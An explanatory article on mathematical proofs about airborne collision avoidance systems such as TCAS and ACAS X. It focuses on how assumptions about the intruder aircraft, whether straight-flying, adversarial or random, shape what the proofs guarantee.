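# Adversarial intruder models in proofs of aircraft collision avoidance

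## Collision avoidance and what a safety proof about it claims

An airborne collision avoidance system is cockpit equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a pilot who follows these instructions will stay clear of the other aircraft. Every such proof assumes something about what the other aircraft may do, and much of the proof's worth depends on that assumption.

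Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 250 knots. They are 21,000 feet apart and will meet in about 25 seconds. The system on one of them issues an advisory (pilots call it a resolution advisory), which is an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship and the other is the intruder, a term that doesn't imply bad intent. If the ownship's pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates upward at a quarter of a g, the ownship reaches the advised rate about three seconds later and passes some 460 feet above the intruder, provided the intruder has stayed level.

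Collision avoidance systems aim to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) trace the two distances to the typical size of crewed aircraft, and put the chance that an NMAC is also a real collision below one in ten. The distances define a puck centred on the ownship, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick, which the intruder must never enter. Because the puck allows for the size of the aircraft, simulations and proofs can treat both aircraft as points.

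### Speeds, rates and units

Aviation measures horizontal speed in knots, vertical speed in feet per minute and acceleration in fractions of g, the acceleration of gravity. Calculations usually require converting all three to feet and seconds.

| Quantity | Usual unit | Conversion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | foot, nautical mile | 1 nautical mile = 6,076 ft = 1,852 m | 500 ft = 152 m; 100 ft = 30 m |
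| Closure rate | knot | 1 knot = 1.69 ft/s = 0.51 m/s | 500 knots = 844 ft/s |
| Vertical rate | ft/min | 60 ft/min = 1 ft/s | 1,500 ft/min = 25 ft/s; 2,500 ft/min = 42 ft/s |
| Vertical acceleration | g | 1 g = 32.2 ft/s² = 9.81 m/s² | g/4 = 8.0 ft/s²; g/3 = 10.7 ft/s² |

The closure rate is the speed at which the horizontal distance between the aircraft shrinks, and it depends on direction as well as airspeed. An aircraft at 250 knots that overtakes another at 230 knots closes at only 20 knots. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 250 knots each close at 500 knots, and two jets cruising at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or about 1,520 feet per second. An intruder can therefore raise the closure rate by turning towards the ownship without flying faster.

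*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lists sixteen vertical advisories. The mildest forbid climbing or descending faster than 2,000 ft/min, and the most demanding require a climb or descent of at least 2,500 ft/min. Most have a pilot delay of five seconds and an acceleration of g/4, but advisories that strengthen an earlier one have a delay of three seconds and an acceleration of g/3.

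These numbers determine how late an advisory can come. From level flight at the intruder's altitude, the ownship needs between ten and eleven seconds to open a gap of 100 feet: five for the pilot's delay, three to build up the climb rate, and the rest at a steady 25 feet per second. The advisory must therefore come while the aircraft are still about 9,400 feet apart at a closure rate of 500 knots, or about 16,500 feet apart at 900 knots.

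### The last layer of separation

Most aircraft on conflicting paths never get close enough to need a collision avoidance system. Airspace design separates many of them before take-off, for example by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. Air traffic controllers then keep aircraft apart by giving pilots instructions, and in less structured airspace pilots do it by looking out of the window. Collision avoidance systems act after these measures, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

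The layers together work very well. Katz and colleagues estimate that the mid-air collision risk for jet transports fell by a factor of nearly one hundred between 1970 and 2025, to about one collision per 650 million flight hours, while traffic grew eightfold. But by the time a collision avoidance system issues an advisory, something earlier has usually gone wrong, so it is risky to assume in a proof that the intruder will carry on as planned.

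### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

Most airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which came into wide use in the mid-1990s. TCAS projects each aircraft's path forward in a straight line at constant speed, then computes how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment. If both the time and the distance are below set thresholds, it prepares an advisory.

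Katz and colleagues describe TCAS's choice of advisory in two steps. TCAS first projects a standard climb and a standard descent for the ownship, each with a five-second pilot delay, and takes the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point. It then tries the available advisories in that direction and picks the weakest one that gives enough separation. In their example, the required separation is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Neither limiting the climb to 500 ft/min nor stopping it entirely gives enough separation. Descending at 1,500 ft/min does, so TCAS issues that advisory instead of the stronger 2,500 ft/min descent.

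In simulation studies, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both pilots complied. It can perform poorly when an aircraft departs from the path TCAS projects for it, which Katz and colleagues count as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and its rules interact so closely that engineers find it hard to change one safely.

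ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support at the start of the 2010s, replaces the rules with a large table. In the version for airliners, five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of these values, the table lists a numerical penalty for every available advisory. The system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest penalty.

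Engineers compute the expected penalty of each advisory in advance. They assign a large penalty to a collision and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, so that the system does not alert pilots unnecessarily. The computation starts at the moment of collision and works backwards in time, and at each step it finds the expected penalty of every advisory, averaged over what might happen next. It models the intruder's pilot as a source of random accelerations. Sensors never give an exact position, so in flight ACAS X looks up the expected penalties for a set of likely situations and takes their weighted average. It then adds further penalties for practical reasons, such as one that discourages descending close to the ground.

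The resulting table can recommend no advisory even when a collision is imminent. In a simplified example that Katz and colleagues plot, this happens in a region just in front of the intruder, where neither a climb nor a descent could prevent the collision and an alert would only add a penalty. No proof can therefore establish safety from every starting position, however well the intruder behaves.

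When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, the systems coordinate. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". ACAS X on the receiving aircraft then applies a very large penalty to every climb advisory. Avoidance still depends on both pilots following their advisories, and many intruders carry no such system.

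### Where the ACAS X variants stand

ACAS Xa is the direct successor to TCAS on large aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds modes for special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced runways. Their current technical standard dates from June 2023. The FAA stopped taking new applications for TCAS equipment in March 2022, but eighteen months later Maggard (2023) told manufacturers in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had yet applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit. Meanwhile, *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, admitted ACAS Xa as an alternative to the latest version of TCAS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) did the same for large turbine aeroplanes in European airspace. The FAA has yet to finish its guidance on installing ACAS Xa. In March 2026 it expected to finish in January 2027, but by June it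 had moved the date to April 2027.

ACAS Xu serves larger uncrewed aircraft. These often climb too slowly to rely on vertical advisories alone, so the system can also advise turns. Its standard dates from December 2020, and the FAA signed the matching equipment order on 26 February 2026 (FAA, 2026). Installation guidance should follow in June 2028. A related system, ACAS sXu, is for small drones.

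ACAS Xr is the least finished. The standards body RTCA (2024) describes it as a system for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, with or without a pilot on board. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on the draft standard in March 2026, and the FAA's June status report (2026) still listed it as work in progress.

### Simulation and proof

Regulators accept these systems mainly on evidence from simulations, backed by flight tests. Developers build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, generate encounters from it and count the NMACs. The model behind ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. If an NMAC has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of runs, although sampling dangerous cases more often can reduce that number. Flight tests cover far fewer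 encounters; the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted ones in its two main development campaigns.

A simulation of this kind estimates how often the system fails, which is what a regulator most needs to know. It cannot show that failure is impossible, because a dangerous encounter may lie between two that the developers simulated.

A proof instead shows that if the assumptions hold, no NMAC occurs. It covers every case the assumptions allow, including infinitely many combinations of position and speed, because it uses symbols where a simulation needs specific numbers. The usual method is to find a condition on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, called a safe region, and show that the encounter starts inside the region, that no permitted action by either aircraft leads out of it, and that no state inside it is an NMAC. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies every step.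 Cleaveland and colleagues used the program KeYmaera X.

Machine checking makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it does not show that the assumptions are true of real aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues make assumptions about the starting position, the acceleration the ownship can produce, and the behaviour of the intruder. Their theorem covers any advisory that passes the safe-region test, whatever system issued it. It does not establish that the ACAS X table issues only such advisories. Checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, because interpolation divides it into 29,212,664 regions.

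### Why the intruder needs limits

In the encounter between the two airliners, the ownship climbed and the intruder stayed level. Suppose instead that the intruder's pilot, perhaps in confusion, begins to climb at the same moment and just as hard, so the vertical gap stays at zero. If the ownship reverses into a descent, an intruder with better performance can reverse too, and catch up. No manoeuvre by the ownship can solve this, because the intruder can match it.

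The claim one would most like to prove, that the ownship avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does, is therefore false. Cleaveland and colleagues cap the intruder's vertical acceleration at a constant, *c*. They call the cap "necessary to prove meaningful safety properties" but concede that it narrows the range of encounters to which those properties apply.

At the other extreme, earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. This makes the claim provable, but it then covers very little of what an intruder might do. If the intruder in the example drifts upward at 300 ft/min for the last twenty seconds, it gains 100 feet, and the ownship still passes about 360 feet above it. Neither aircraft is in danger, but the theorem no longer applies because the intruder has left its straight line. Nor does the theorem apply to an intruder that climbs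 fast enough to cause a collision.

A useful limit lies somewhere between these extremes, but it is not obvious where. A looser limit covers more of what real pilots do, but it requires more of the ownship and leaves fewer starting positions from which escape is certain. Cleaveland and colleagues keep *c* as a symbol, so their result holds for any value that leaves the ownship enough acceleration in reserve. Anyone applying the theorem to a real aircraft must choose a value for *c* and have some reason to believe the intruder will stay below it.

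## Nondeterministic, adversarial and probabilistic intruders

The cap *c* limits how hard an intruder can manoeuvre, but not how it chooses among the manoeuvres allowed. The intruder might ignore the ownship, respond to it or drift at random, and a theorem that holds for one of these behaviours can fail for another.

Kuchar and Yang's 1997 *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods* sorts 33 conflict models, most of them for aircraft, by how they project a path into the future. Nominal projection extends the present course, usually in a straight line, and ignores the chance that the aircraft will do something else. Worst-case projection assumes the most harmful manoeuvre, such as a turn directly towards the other aircraft. Probabilistic projection weights many possible paths by how likely each one is. Eighteen of the models, including TCAS, are nominal, nine are probabilistic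 and six are worst-case.

For proofs, the worst-case group needs to be divided further into nondeterministic and adversarial intruders. A nondeterministic intruder may follow any path within its limits, and the proof has to cover every such path. An adversarial intruder can follow the same paths but chooses among them during the encounter, knowing what the ownship has done so far. Kuchar and Yang's six worst-case models include both kinds. One tested for conflicts under the worst turns or speed changes an aircraft might make, and another used game theory to find avoidance manoeuvres.

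In a proof, the word "nondeterministic" involves no probabilities, but engineers also use it for random variation. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues use the first sense in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, which presents a method they developed to independently evaluate the final version of ACAS X. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues use the second in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, where they call flight paths non-deterministic because sensor noise and pilot performance vary.

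### One encounter with four intruders

The two airliners from the earlier example are level, head-on and 25 seconds apart when the ownship receives its advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. Suppose that the intruder can climb or descend at up to 1,000 ft/min and, to keep the arithmetic simple, can reach any such rate instantly.

An intruder on its nominal path stays level, and an ownship that climbs at exactly 1,500 ft/min passes about 460 feet above it.

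A nondeterministic intruder may also stay level, but one of its other paths is a steady climb at 1,000 ft/min. On that path it gains about 415 feet by the time the aircraft meet and is only 45 feet below the ownship, which is an NMAC. The ownship's 1,500 ft/min climb is therefore not safe against every path. A 2,500 ft/min climb is safe against all of them, because with the same pilot delay and acceleration the ownship gains about 725 feet and passes some 300 feet above even the fastest-climbing intruder.

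An adversarial intruder is no more dangerous than a nondeterministic one while the ownship's manoeuvre is fixed, because the proof already covers any path its reactions could produce. It becomes more dangerous when the ownship's pilot has a choice. Suppose the ownship can manage only 1,500 ft/min, but its pilot may go up or down and knows the intruder's whole path in advance. The pilot then always has a safe option, which is to descend if the intruder will end up higher and climb otherwise. An intruder that learns of the pilot's decision immediately can defeat this plan by going the same way at 1,000 ft/min, which brings the gap back to 45 feet. If the intruder had to wait until the ownship visibly moved, after the five-second pilot delay, it would cover only about 335 feet and miss by roughly 125 feet.

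Suppose a random intruder's vertical acceleration takes a new value each second, with mean zero and standard deviation 3 ft/s². After 25 seconds, the standard deviation of the intruder's altitude is about 215 feet. The chance of an NMAC is then about 4% if the ownship climbs at 1,500 ft/min and about 0.2% if it climbs at 2,500 ft/min. No climb reduces the chance to zero, because a run of accelerations large enough to cause an NMAC is always possible.

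### The order of the choices

The example of the all-knowing pilot shows that the order of "for every" and "there is" changes a claim's meaning. For every intruder path there is a safe manoeuvre, but there is no single manoeuvre that is safe against every path. Logicians call these phrases quantifiers and write them ∀ and ∃. If *o* is the ownship's manoeuvre and *i* is the intruder's path, we can make three different claims about an advisory.

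| Claim | Order | Kind of proof | "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every manoeuvre that follows the advisory is safe against every intruder path | ∀*o* ∀*i* | Hybrid system | False: a climb at exactly 1,500 ft/min can end in an NMAC |
| Some manoeuvre that follows the advisory is safe against every intruder path | ∃*o* ∀*i* | Hybrid game | True: a climb at 2,500 ft/min is safe |
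| For every intruder path, some manoeuvre that follows the advisory is safe | ∀*i* ∃*o* | Neither, since the pilot would have to know the future | True |

A hybrid system proof must show that every flight is safe, whatever the ownship's pilot and the intruder do within the limits of the model. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* to identify where ACAS X's advice is safe. Their theorem assumes that the intruder holds its course, but it covers any ownship pilot who complies with the advice, even minimally.

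A hybrid game proof assumes that the ownship's pilot chooses well among the responses an advisory allows. It can therefore cover intruders that manoeuvre, because it doesn't have to show that every allowed response is safe against every path the intruder might take. However, the guarantee is weaker for an inattentive pilot. For example, a pilot who sees "1,500 ft/min or more" and climbs at exactly 1,500 has obeyed the advisory, but the theorem guarantees only that a safe response was available, not that this climb is safe.

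One remedy is to make the advisory stricter. If it required 2,500 ft/min, every pilot who complied would be safe from this intruder, and the stronger ∀*o* ∀*i* claim would hold. But the ownship would then climb more violently even when the intruder stayed level, as it does in most encounters. Another remedy is to tell the pilot which permitted response is safe. This requires extracting the strategy from the game, and *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) presents a method for synthesising such strategies automatically.

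### A logic for games

A proof about a game requires a precise statement of the game's rules. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) provides a small programming language for describing hybrid games and a set of proof rules for reasoning about them. The two players are traditionally called Angel and Demon, but the names don't indicate which player is good.

| Notation | What happens in the game |
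|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | The variable *x* takes the value *e*; nobody has a choice |
| ?*Q* | Angel loses at once unless condition *Q* is true |
| α ∪ β | Angel chooses whether to play game α or game β |
| α ; β | The players play α and then β |
| α* | The players repeat α; Angel decides after each round whether to go on, but must stop eventually |
| *x*′ = *f*(*x*) & *Q* | *x* changes as the differential equation dictates; Angel decides for how long, but *Q* must stay true throughout |
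| α^d | The players play α with their roles swapped |

Angel makes every decision in the table except those inside α^d, where the dual operator gives them to Demon. Platzer compares this to turning a chessboard around so that the players change sides.

A player can also assign any number to a variable, written *x* := \*. Adding a test after the assignment is the standard way to limit an intruder. In the game *a* := \* ; ?(−*c* ≤ *a* ≤ *c*), the player picks an acceleration *a* and loses immediately if *a* exceeds the cap *c* in either direction. The proof therefore only has to cover intruders that stay within their limits.

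The winning condition φ, such as "no NMAC", is specified separately from the game α. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a winning strategy, one that makes φ true at the end whatever Demon does. The formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy that makes φ true whatever Angel does. The ACAS X proofs use [α]φ, so the ownship is Demon and the intruder is Angel. Other work, such as *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), instead makes Angel the player under our control.

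The notation also shows how the two kinds of proof are related. If a game contains no dual operator, Demon makes no choices, so Demon can win only if φ holds whatever Angel chooses. [α]φ is then exactly the hybrid system claim that every run is safe. Putting the dual operator around the ownship's choice of acceleration gives that choice to Demon and turns one "for every" into "there is", without requiring changes to the rest of the model.

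Platzer proves that from every starting state, exactly one of the players has a winning strategy. So if the ownship cannot guarantee its safety from some position, the intruder has a strategy that forces an NMAC from there. A failed hybrid system proof shows only that some combination of choices leads to an NMAC, and the worst of those choices may be the ownship pilot's.

The players take turns, and each knows the exact state of the game when choosing. Giving the intruder this knowledge makes the ownship's task harder and the theorem stronger. But a real ownship knows less than the proof assumes, because altitude reports are rounded and bearing estimates are poor, as Katz and colleagues explain.

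### Who moves when in the ACAS X model

Cleaveland and colleagues use this logic to turn an encounter into a game. In outline, its moves come in this order:

( *advisory* ; (*ownship's acceleration*)^d ; ( *intruder's acceleration* ; *flight* )\* )\*

The intruder's side first picks an advisory. The ownship then commits to an acceleration, the intruder picks its own acceleration within limits, and both aircraft fly on for a while. The inner repetition lets the intruder change its acceleration any number of times while the ownship keeps the one it chose. The ownship can choose again only when the outer repetition brings a new advisory.

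The intruder's side chooses what the ownship's own equipment advises, so the ownship must be able to survive every advisory the model allows, including the least helpful. If the ownship could choose, the theorem would establish only that some advisory is safe, and the pilot's display might show a different one.

Platzer recommends the same precaution for time. Neither pilot controls when the flight ends, so a careful model leaves that choice to the opponent of the player the theorem is about. When the theorem is about the ownship, the intruder's side can stop the flight at any instant and check for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so the ownship must stay safe throughout. If the ownship made the choice, it could win by ending the flight before the aircraft met.

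The ownship's commitment also puts it at a disadvantage. In the example, the intruder might climb for ten seconds, level off as if the danger had passed, and then climb again, and the ownship would have to stay safe throughout without adjusting its acceleration. An ownship that could respond to each change would be safe from at least as many starting positions. The restriction is still reasonable for collision avoidance, because an airline pilot is supposed to follow an advisory rather than try to outmaneuver the other aircraft.

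An intruder in this game holds its acceleration constant between choices. It can change acceleration any finite number of times, at intervals as short as it likes, so it can very closely approximate a smoothly varying acceleration. Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) instead lets players steer continuously while the aircraft move, as in the pursuit games that other researchers solve numerically.

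### Why assume an adversary when nobody wants a collision

One objection to proofs about adversarial intruders is that they are unnecessary because pilots want to survive. Airline crews do not observe which maneuver another aircraft has committed to and then steer to cause an accident.

Cleaveland and colleagues say that their adversary represents confusion and conflicting decisions, not malice. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew descended in response to a TCAS advisory, while the other followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. Neither crew meant harm, but each cancelled out the other's manoeuvre, as a hostile pilot would have done. Platzer similarly distinguishes true competition, as in a football match between robots, from analytic competition, in which two parties who don't know each other's aims "compete accidentally rather than on purpose". A proof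 that holds for a hostile pilot also holds for a confused one, without anyone having to predict what form the confusion will take.

This answer justifies including the bad cases, but it doesn't make them likely. Kuchar and Yang warn that the worst manoeuvre may be extremely improbable and that guarding against it can severely reduce how much traffic an airspace can hold. Their warning applies most directly to systems that decide when to alert by assuming the worst, which would constantly interrupt pilots. A proof doesn't alert pilots, but its worst-case assumption makes the safe region exclude positions from which a real ownship would almost always escape.

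An adversarial model ignores any help the intruder might give. Two crews who both want to avoid a collision can cooperate, as they do when their collision avoidance systems coordinate. A two-player zero-sum game cannot represent this shared aim. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) argues that such games give overly conservative results when players share a safety goal, and extends differential game logic to three players who may form coalitions.

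Butte also proves that the extended logic is no more powerful than the original. Any question about a particular coalition reduces to a two-player game between its members and everyone else. The ACAS X model contains one such grouping, since it combines the intruder with whatever selects the advisory. A model of two cooperating aircraft could group the ownship with the intruder instead, but its theorem would not apply if one crew followed the air traffic controller rather than the advisory.

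### The random intruder inside ACAS X

In the calculation behind the ACAS X table, the intruder's random vertical acceleration at each time step follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Small accelerations are more likely than large ones, and upward ones are as likely as downward ones. On average the intruder therefore follows its nominal path, but its path becomes more uncertain further into the future.

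A probabilistic intruder model makes it possible to weigh safety against unnecessary alerts, which neither the straight-line nor the adversarial model allows. Kuchar and Yang considered it a reasonable balance between relying too heavily on the projected path and being too cautious about the worst case. According to Katz and colleagues, systems that plan for later corrections handle random behaviour much better than those that commit to a single path at the outset.

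The random intruder doesn't react to the ownship, and each of its accelerations is independent of the one before. Under this model, the chance that an intruder accelerates upwards in five successive seconds is one in 32, whereas for a pilot who has misheard an instruction and begun to climb, it is close to one. ACAS X partly makes up for this by looking up the situation again as the encounter develops, so once an intruder has started to climb, the next calculation uses its new vertical rate. The model still underestimates the chance that the same pilot will keep accelerating.

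Probabilistic model checking can analyse a random intruder without simulating it. The technique takes a finite-state model, follows every possible transition along with its probability, and computes the chance of reaching an NMAC. The result has no sampling error, however small the probability. In 2014, von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied the technique to ACAS X in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* and found the off-the-shelf tools inadequate for that system.

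Cleaveland and colleagues criticise the intruder in that analysis, which takes a random walk. For the airliners, the 1,500 ft/min climb avoids an NMAC with the random intruder about 96% of the time, but fails against an adversary that can climb at 1,000 ft/min. The 2,500 ft/min climb always avoids an NMAC against that adversary, but leaves a 0.2% chance of one with the random intruder, whose accelerations can carry it beyond the adversary's limit. The ownship can therefore have a low probability of collision without having a winning strategy, and a strategy that always wins against a limited intruder may still leave some risk of collision with a random one. The probability is also only as accurate as the distribution used to calculate it, which developers have to fit to radar data.

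### A correct program with no intruder in its proof

Some proofs about collision avoidance concern only the software. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, verified a monitor that warns an uncrewed aircraft when it is no longer "well clear" of another. The programmer specifies the monitor in Copilot, a language NASA uses for programs that monitor experimental aircraft, and a compiler translates the specification into C, the language of much aircraft software. Another tool then proves that, given the same inputs, the C program and the specification raise the same alarms at the same moments.

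The monitor works from the intruder's position and velocity relative to the ownship. If these are the vectors **s** and **v**, the two aircraft will be closest horizontally after a time

*t* = −(**s** · **v**) / |**v**|²

provided neither changes course. For the two airliners this gives about 25 seconds. The horizontal test fails if the aircraft are already too close, or if *t* is short and the projected distance at that moment is too small. A similar test applies to altitude, and the monitor raises its alarm when both fail.

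The formula assumes a nominal intruder. Suppose two aircraft approach on parallel tracks one nautical mile apart, and the monitor's distance threshold is 4,000 feet. The projected distance is over 6,000 feet, so no alarm sounds. If the intruder then turns towards the ownship, the monitor will raise the alarm once the new projected distance falls below the threshold. The proof does not establish whether there will still be time to escape.

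In one respect, this proof is more general than any about ACAS X. It holds for every sequence of positions and velocities, including those no aircraft could fly, and needs no limit on the intruder's acceleration. This is possible because the proof concerns only whether two programs agree, not how far apart two aircraft are. Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which shows that the code matches the specification, from validation, which shows that the specification achieves what its designers intended.

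The verification of the well-clear monitor had only one substantial proof goal, which the tool solved in less than a second. It could be this fast because it treats decimal arithmetic as a black box, checking that both programs perform the same operations in the same order but not what those operations compute. If the programmer had left out the minus sign in the formula for *t*, the compiler would have copied the mistake into the C code, and the proof would still have succeeded.

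## Intruders that fly straight or follow a known plan

Like the well-clear monitor, the proof by Jeannin and colleagues assumes that the intruder flies straight. But it is about the aircraft rather than the software, and it establishes the positions and speeds from which a given ACAS X advisory is certain to prevent an NMAC.

### What the proof assumes

Their proof rests on four assumptions about how the aircraft move.

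| Assumption | Typical values | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The relative horizontal velocity stays constant | 0 to 1,000 knots | Turns and changes of airspeed |
| The intruder's vertical speed stays constant | −5,000 to +5,000 ft/min | An intruder that levels off, or starts to climb or descend |
| The ownship's vertical acceleration has a limit | g/2 in either direction | More violent manoeuvres |
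| The ownship's pilot responds within a fixed delay, with at least a minimum acceleration | 5 s and g/4, or 3 s and g/3 | Pilots who respond late, weakly or not at all |

Jeannin and colleagues write that these restrictions make the verification possible but "weaken the overall safety guarantees". The table gives typical values, but the proof treats each one as a symbol, so it also holds for a slower pilot or a less agile ownship.

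In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) also assume that the ownship knows every position and velocity exactly, and that the intruder has no collision avoidance system, since such a system would tell its pilot to manoeuvre. They defend the assumption that the intruder flies straight on the grounds that most aircraft do so most of the time. But how aircraft usually fly is a poor guide to encounters in which something has already gone wrong. Even when nobody has made a mistake, an airliner climbing fast towards its assigned altitude will level off when it gets there. In their longer article, Jeannin and colleagues concede that levelling off may be more likely than continuing at a high vertical rate.

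### From a flight path to a safe region

A constant velocity makes the intruder easy to reason about, because we can subtract it from the ownship's velocity and treat the intruder as standing still. Suppose the advisory is to climb. The pilot can comply in infinitely many ways, but for an intruder below the ownship only the laziest of them matters. Jeannin and colleagues call this the nominal trajectory: the ownship accelerates upwards at the minimum rate *a* until it reaches the advised climb rate *u*, then holds that rate. If its vertical speed at the start is *v*, then *t* seconds later it has gained a height of

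*z*(*t*) = *vt* + *at*²/2, as long as *t* < (*u* − *v*)/*a*

*z*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*), from then on.

The first formula describes a parabola and the second a straight line. Every pilot who complies is on this path or above it. An intruder that is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally is therefore safe from all of them. Let *r* be the horizontal distance at the start, *k* the closure rate and *h* the intruder's height above the ownship. The safe region then consists of all the states in which, for every *t* from zero onwards,

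|*r* − *kt*| > 500 or *h* < *z*(*t*) − 100.

There is no matching safe region above the path, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb. A pilot who climbs quickly could fly up into an intruder that they would have passed beneath in a slower climb.

A computer cannot try every value of *t*, so Jeannin and colleagues also worked out the boundary of the region by hand. If the ownship reaches the advised rate before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, the boundary is

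*h* < (*u*/*k*)(*r* − 500) − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) − 100.

The first term on the right is the height the ownship would gain if it climbed at the full rate from the start. The second subtracts the height lost because the ownship accelerates gradually, and the last is half the thickness of the puck. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the two descriptions of the region are equivalent. They needed both because the version with "for every *t*" was much easier to prove safe but much slower to check.

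These formulas assume a head-on encounter, but they also work for other angles if the 500 is replaced by √(500² − *n*²), where *n* is the horizontal distance in feet at which the aircraft would pass each other. If *n* is 300, for example, the 500 becomes 400. If *n* is more than 500, no NMAC can occur at any altitude. This substitution requires both aircraft to fly straight, because a turn by either one would change *n*.

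### How late a climb advisory can come

In one example, a level ownship and a level intruder at the same height close head-on at 800 feet per second (474 knots). The advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 feet per second), and the pilot responds at once with an acceleration of g/4. The ownship gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach that rate and another 61 feet in the next 2.4 seconds, so it rises 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The aircraft close by about 4,450 feet in that time and must still be 500 feet apart at the end, so the advisory must come when they are at least 4,950 feet apart.

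The pilot's delay raises this distance, by an amount that depends on what the ownship does in the meantime.

| Before responding, the ownship | Time to gain 100 ft | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| does not delay | 5.6 s | 4,950 ft |
| stays level for 5 s | 10.6 s | 8,950 ft |
| accelerates downwards at g/2 for 5 s | 44.7 s | 36,200 ft |

In the last case the ownship is descending at 80 feet per second when its pilot responds, and it sinks about 600 feet before it starts to climb. The two airliners from the earlier example, 21,000 feet apart, are well inside the safe region if the ownship stays level during the delay, but outside it if the model allows this dive. Jeannin and colleagues accept that assuming g/2 in the wrong direction may be unrealistic. The model is lopsided because it allows for worst-case behavior by the pilot who received the advisory but assumes that the other pilot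 flies perfectly steadily.

### Comparing the safe regions with the ACAS X table

A program can use the safe regions to check the ACAS X table without simulating flights. At each grid point, it looks up the advisory with the best score and tests whether the state lies in that advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues call a state a counterexample if the chosen advisory fails the test and another available advisory passes. If no available advisory passes, the state is unresolvable, and the failure is not an error in the table.

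In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tried this on a July 2014 version of the table. They examined 4,461,600 head-on states with no advisory yet in force and assumed that the pilot responds at once. The table's output failed in 44,306 states (about 1%), of which 11,524 were unresolvable and 32,782 were counterexamples.

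Jeannin and colleagues next checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points of a newer version of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3%. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they included the unresolvable states. In the later article, Jeannin and colleagues apply the test only to the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory is in force. About 15 billion of those, or nearly 8%, are counterexamples, and another 10 to 13 billion are unresolvable.

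These percentages are not failure rates, because the grid points lie closer together where encounters are more dangerous, and real aircraft pass through some points far more often than others.

If the ownship barely changes its vertical speed while the pilot reacts, lengthening the reaction delay from zero to five seconds reduces the number of counterexamples from 15.38 billion to 14.79 billion. The number of unresolvable states, where no advisory could help, rises from 10.42 billion to 10.96 billion, so most of the missing counterexamples have probably become unresolvable.

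In one counterexample, the two aircraft are head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If neither pilot does anything, their altitudes cross while they are still about 1,900 feet apart, and the ownship passes some 560 feet above the intruder. But the table issues "Do Not Climb". If the ownship's pilot levels off immediately, the ownship gains only another 68 feet, and the intruder descends to within about 32 feet of its altitude as they meet, resulting in an NMAC that would not have happened without the advisory.

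The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour through simulation and were already correcting it. The comparison did uncover a similar case, which the developers traced mainly to the table's poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet. Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers were improving those estimates as a result.

In other counterexamples, the table issues no advisory when it should. One begins with the intruder 1,000 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min. The aircraft are 150 feet apart horizontally and closing at 20 ft/s. If the ownship climbs for one second before it receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min, the intruder enters the back edge of the puck from above about half a minute later, when the two aircraft are moving apart horizontally. An immediate advisory to descend would have prevented this.

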